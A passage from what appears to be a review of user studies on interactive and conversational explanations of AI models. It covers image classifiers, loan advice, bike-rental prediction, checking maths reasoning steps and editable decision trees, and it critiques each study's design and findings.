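| Grad-CAM | Rereading | 81% | 79% |

Conversation clearly helped more than rereading, and both took about the same time, so extra minutes can't explain the difference. The gains are modest, since fifteen points is less than one extra correct choice out of five. People who had Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap, did better before asking any questions than people who had LIME did after the conversation, so the explanation method mattered far more than the conversation.

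Many of the participants' 397 questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Practitioners would already know much of this, so they might gain less.

The study also can't show that conversation helps people reject plausible but wrong explanations, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose photos for which the better networks had more reasonable explanations. For example, the best network might highlight a cat's head and body while a worse one highlighted the background. Someone who always picked the most sensible-looking explanation would have done very well. A harder test would include a poor network with a sensible-looking explanation.

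People who talked to the expert also came to trust the explanation methods more, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Trust rose even in the LIME group, whose members still picked the wrong network almost half the time. Zhang and colleagues count this increase as a benefit.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some participants explored explanations of the advice on a dashboard, while others got them through a conversation, where they could ask for attributions, counterfactuals or the result of a what-if probe. Conversation improved understanding and trust only a little compared with the dashboard. Participants relied too much on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when language model agents powered the conversation.

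He and colleagues suspect the illusion of explanatory depth, and think that a language model's fluent answers may make explanations seem more plausible. Their results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues', because accepting bad advice differs from choosing the best network, but they suggest that a conversation can make people more trusting whether or not they should be. The hidden experts explained photos selected to make the explanations useful, whereas a person deciding on a loan has to notice when the advice is wrong.

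*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a real chatbot with written help in a smaller experiment. The researchers trained a generalized additive model to predict hourly bike rentals, using too little data so that it learned some odd patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. They gave the model to 42 working professionals, who could all see its curves and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Half could also question the chatbot, which had access to the model, and the other half could consult a page of written questions and answers.

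Participants then answered questions about the model without this help. General knowledge about cycling wasn't enough, because the right answers depended on the curves the model had learned, so this is one of the few tests that separate what is true of a model from what only sounds true. Participants averaged about 48% on these questions, where guessing would score 20%. They also identified about a third of the regions where the model was most wrong, compared with 17% for guessing.

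Kruschel and colleagues expected the assistant to do better than the written page, but found no difference on either test or in how well people predicted rentals. They describe these results as preliminary, and 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the assistant, so the result is mainly evidence about the effect of making a conversation available.

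### Finding the faulty step

A long argument is easier to check one step at a time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, which step went wrong. Some students saw ordinary text. The others had buttons for moving through the steps, which were shown as highlighted text, lines of simplified code or a graph connecting the quantities in the problem.

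| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The scores for judging solutions are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average, and a format that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They accepted it because a balanced test would have needed 18 questions and might have tired people out.

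Locating the error is a better test, because users can suspect an error without knowing which of the four to seven steps is wrong. Users scored 19 points higher on this measure with the graph than with ordinary text.

But the formats differed in much more than interactivity. The interactive versions put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. The graph version also showed the argument as a diagram. A printed diagram with the same colours might have worked just as well. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click, but don't report whether students who used the buttons more found more errors.

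The paper reports the same overall test result (a statistic of 13.12 and a p-value of 0.004) for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least some of these figures are probably copying mistakes. The paper's separate comparisons of each interactive format with ordinary text support the gains in locating errors, most strongly for the graph, but show no significant difference in response time.

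Students who used the graph averaged 58 seconds per solution, versus 65 with ordinary text. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from thinking longer, which fits the view that tools help by making checks easier. The students could do the arithmetic themselves, and nobody asked them whether the written steps reflected how a model had reached its answer.

### Searching a large set of explanations

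A practitioner may have thousands of explanations to review and time to read only a few. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a tool for this situation. The model under review answers questions about pictures and writes a justification for each answer. Software scores each justification on whether it makes claims the picture supports, favours the model's answer over the alternatives, and mentions the relevant things in the picture. Users can filter by any combination of scores, then open an example to see the picture and the evidence behind each score.

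For instance, a model answers that a cow and a sheep have a symbiotic relationship, when in fact they compete. Its justification gets full marks for mentioning both animals but only 0.33 for how well the picture supports it. Users can find cases like this quickly by filtering for high scores on one measure and low scores on another.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners, most of them PhD students, spent ten minutes with this tool and ten with a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contained the same information, which they could sort but not filter, so this comparison isolates the effect of interaction better than the one with the maths problems. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 problems when using the interactive tool and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet, a difference of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47).

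Hossain and colleagues didn't check whether the flagged problems were real, so they counted an objection even if the participant had misunderstood a good justification. Participants could also flag an automatic score they disagreed with, which isn't a fault in the justification. The result shows that filtering helped people find things to object to. An independent review of those objections would be needed to tell whether filtering also made people more accurate.

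Participants opened about six examples with either version, so they didn't flag more just because they looked at more. They rated the workload almost the same, at 27.0 out of 100 for the interactive tool and 27.8 for the spreadsheet. Interactive features therefore don't have to add effort, although some people found the tool's map of examples cluttered and preferred the simpler spreadsheet for close reading.

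### Editing and the question of who moved

When Chen and colleagues let students rewrite a decision tree, the students became much better at predicting the neural network, but the network also changed to follow their rules. The experiment gives some evidence of how much the students and the network each changed.

Everyone began with a background rule drawn from one part of the data, while the original network learned from the rest. Chen and colleagues split the income and heart disease data by gender, and the house price data by whether the house was more or less than 50 years old. Students who could only read the tree might therefore have learned a rule that suited one gender and then had to predict the outputs of a network trained on the other.

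The table compares the final networks with the background rule. Tree distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other.

| Measure | Reading only | Editing | Editing with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance from the background rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Network's accuracy on the kind of data behind that rule | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

So the networks moved a long way towards what the students already knew. The editors' advantage also appeared before they saw the tree for each case, which is consistent with this. Students predicted each case twice, first with the tree hidden, then with it visible. With the tree hidden, students who had edited it were already right 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 61% to 67% for those who could only read it. Seeing the tree then improved accuracy by an average of 8 points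 for readers, 6 for editors, and 9 for editors with AI help.

Chen and colleagues write that editing also led to larger gains once the explanation was visible, but their figures support this only for house prices. The lack of larger gains elsewhere doesn't count against editing, because editors had less room to improve. It does mean that most of the editors' advantage came from knowing the rules they had written.

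Some students also shifted their views towards the AI's. One wondered why it gave age so little priority, then accepted that age wasn't a strong factor. Another saw the AI keep rejecting age and went along with it. Students accepted about 90% of the AI's suggested edits. They may have learned something from these suggestions or just deferred to them. Chen and colleagues didn't ask students to predict the original network after editing, which could have shown whether they had learned from the suggestions.

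In an earlier exploratory study with the editor, most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over rules that fitted the data better. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Interpretability tools are supposed to counter this preference, but an editing tool can let users act on it. The user writes a plausible explanation, and the software changes the model to make that explanation accurate. This may be a good way to build a model that an expert can oversee, but not to audit an existing one.

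### What the successful designs share

Leaving aside editing, the designs that did better than their comparisons all narrowed what the user had to check and put the relevant evidence next to it. The guiding chatbot named the mistaken inference and showed an explanation that answered the question. The maths interfaces showed the problem beside each step, and the filters led people to justifications whose scores disagreed. The hidden expert addressed whatever confused the person. The credit dashboard, by contrast, had all the necessary information but left people to work out which chart answered which question.

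These studies also made sure people engaged. Xuan and colleagues required at least ten questions to the chatbot, Zhou and colleagues asked for a verdict on every solution, and Hossain and colleagues told participants to look for faults. The conversations with hidden experts averaged 27 turns. In the bike rental study, where the help was optional, most participants didn't use it much and the chatbot made no difference. The practitioners in the 2024 experiment could also ignore the interactive features.

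The studies measured different things, however, and few of them asked whether an explanation was true of a model.

| Study | What people had to get right | Result for the interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Their own inference from an explanation | Better |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their inference about which network was best | Better, with a human expert |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whether a reasoning step was correct | Better, but the layout also changed |
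| Hossain and colleagues | Whether an explanation or its score was faulty | More faults flagged, none verified |
| Chen and colleagues | What the network would predict | Better, but the network also changed |
| Kruschel and colleagues | How the model behaved and where it went wrong | No difference |
| He and colleagues | How the AI worked and when to rely on it | Slightly better understanding, with overreliance |

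Only Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge whether explanations were faulty, and those people had evidence from the picture but not from inside the model. A justification could describe the cow and the sheep perfectly and still give a reason that played no part in the model's answer. To catch that, users would need to change the picture or the question and see how the model's answer changed, which the tool didn't let them do.
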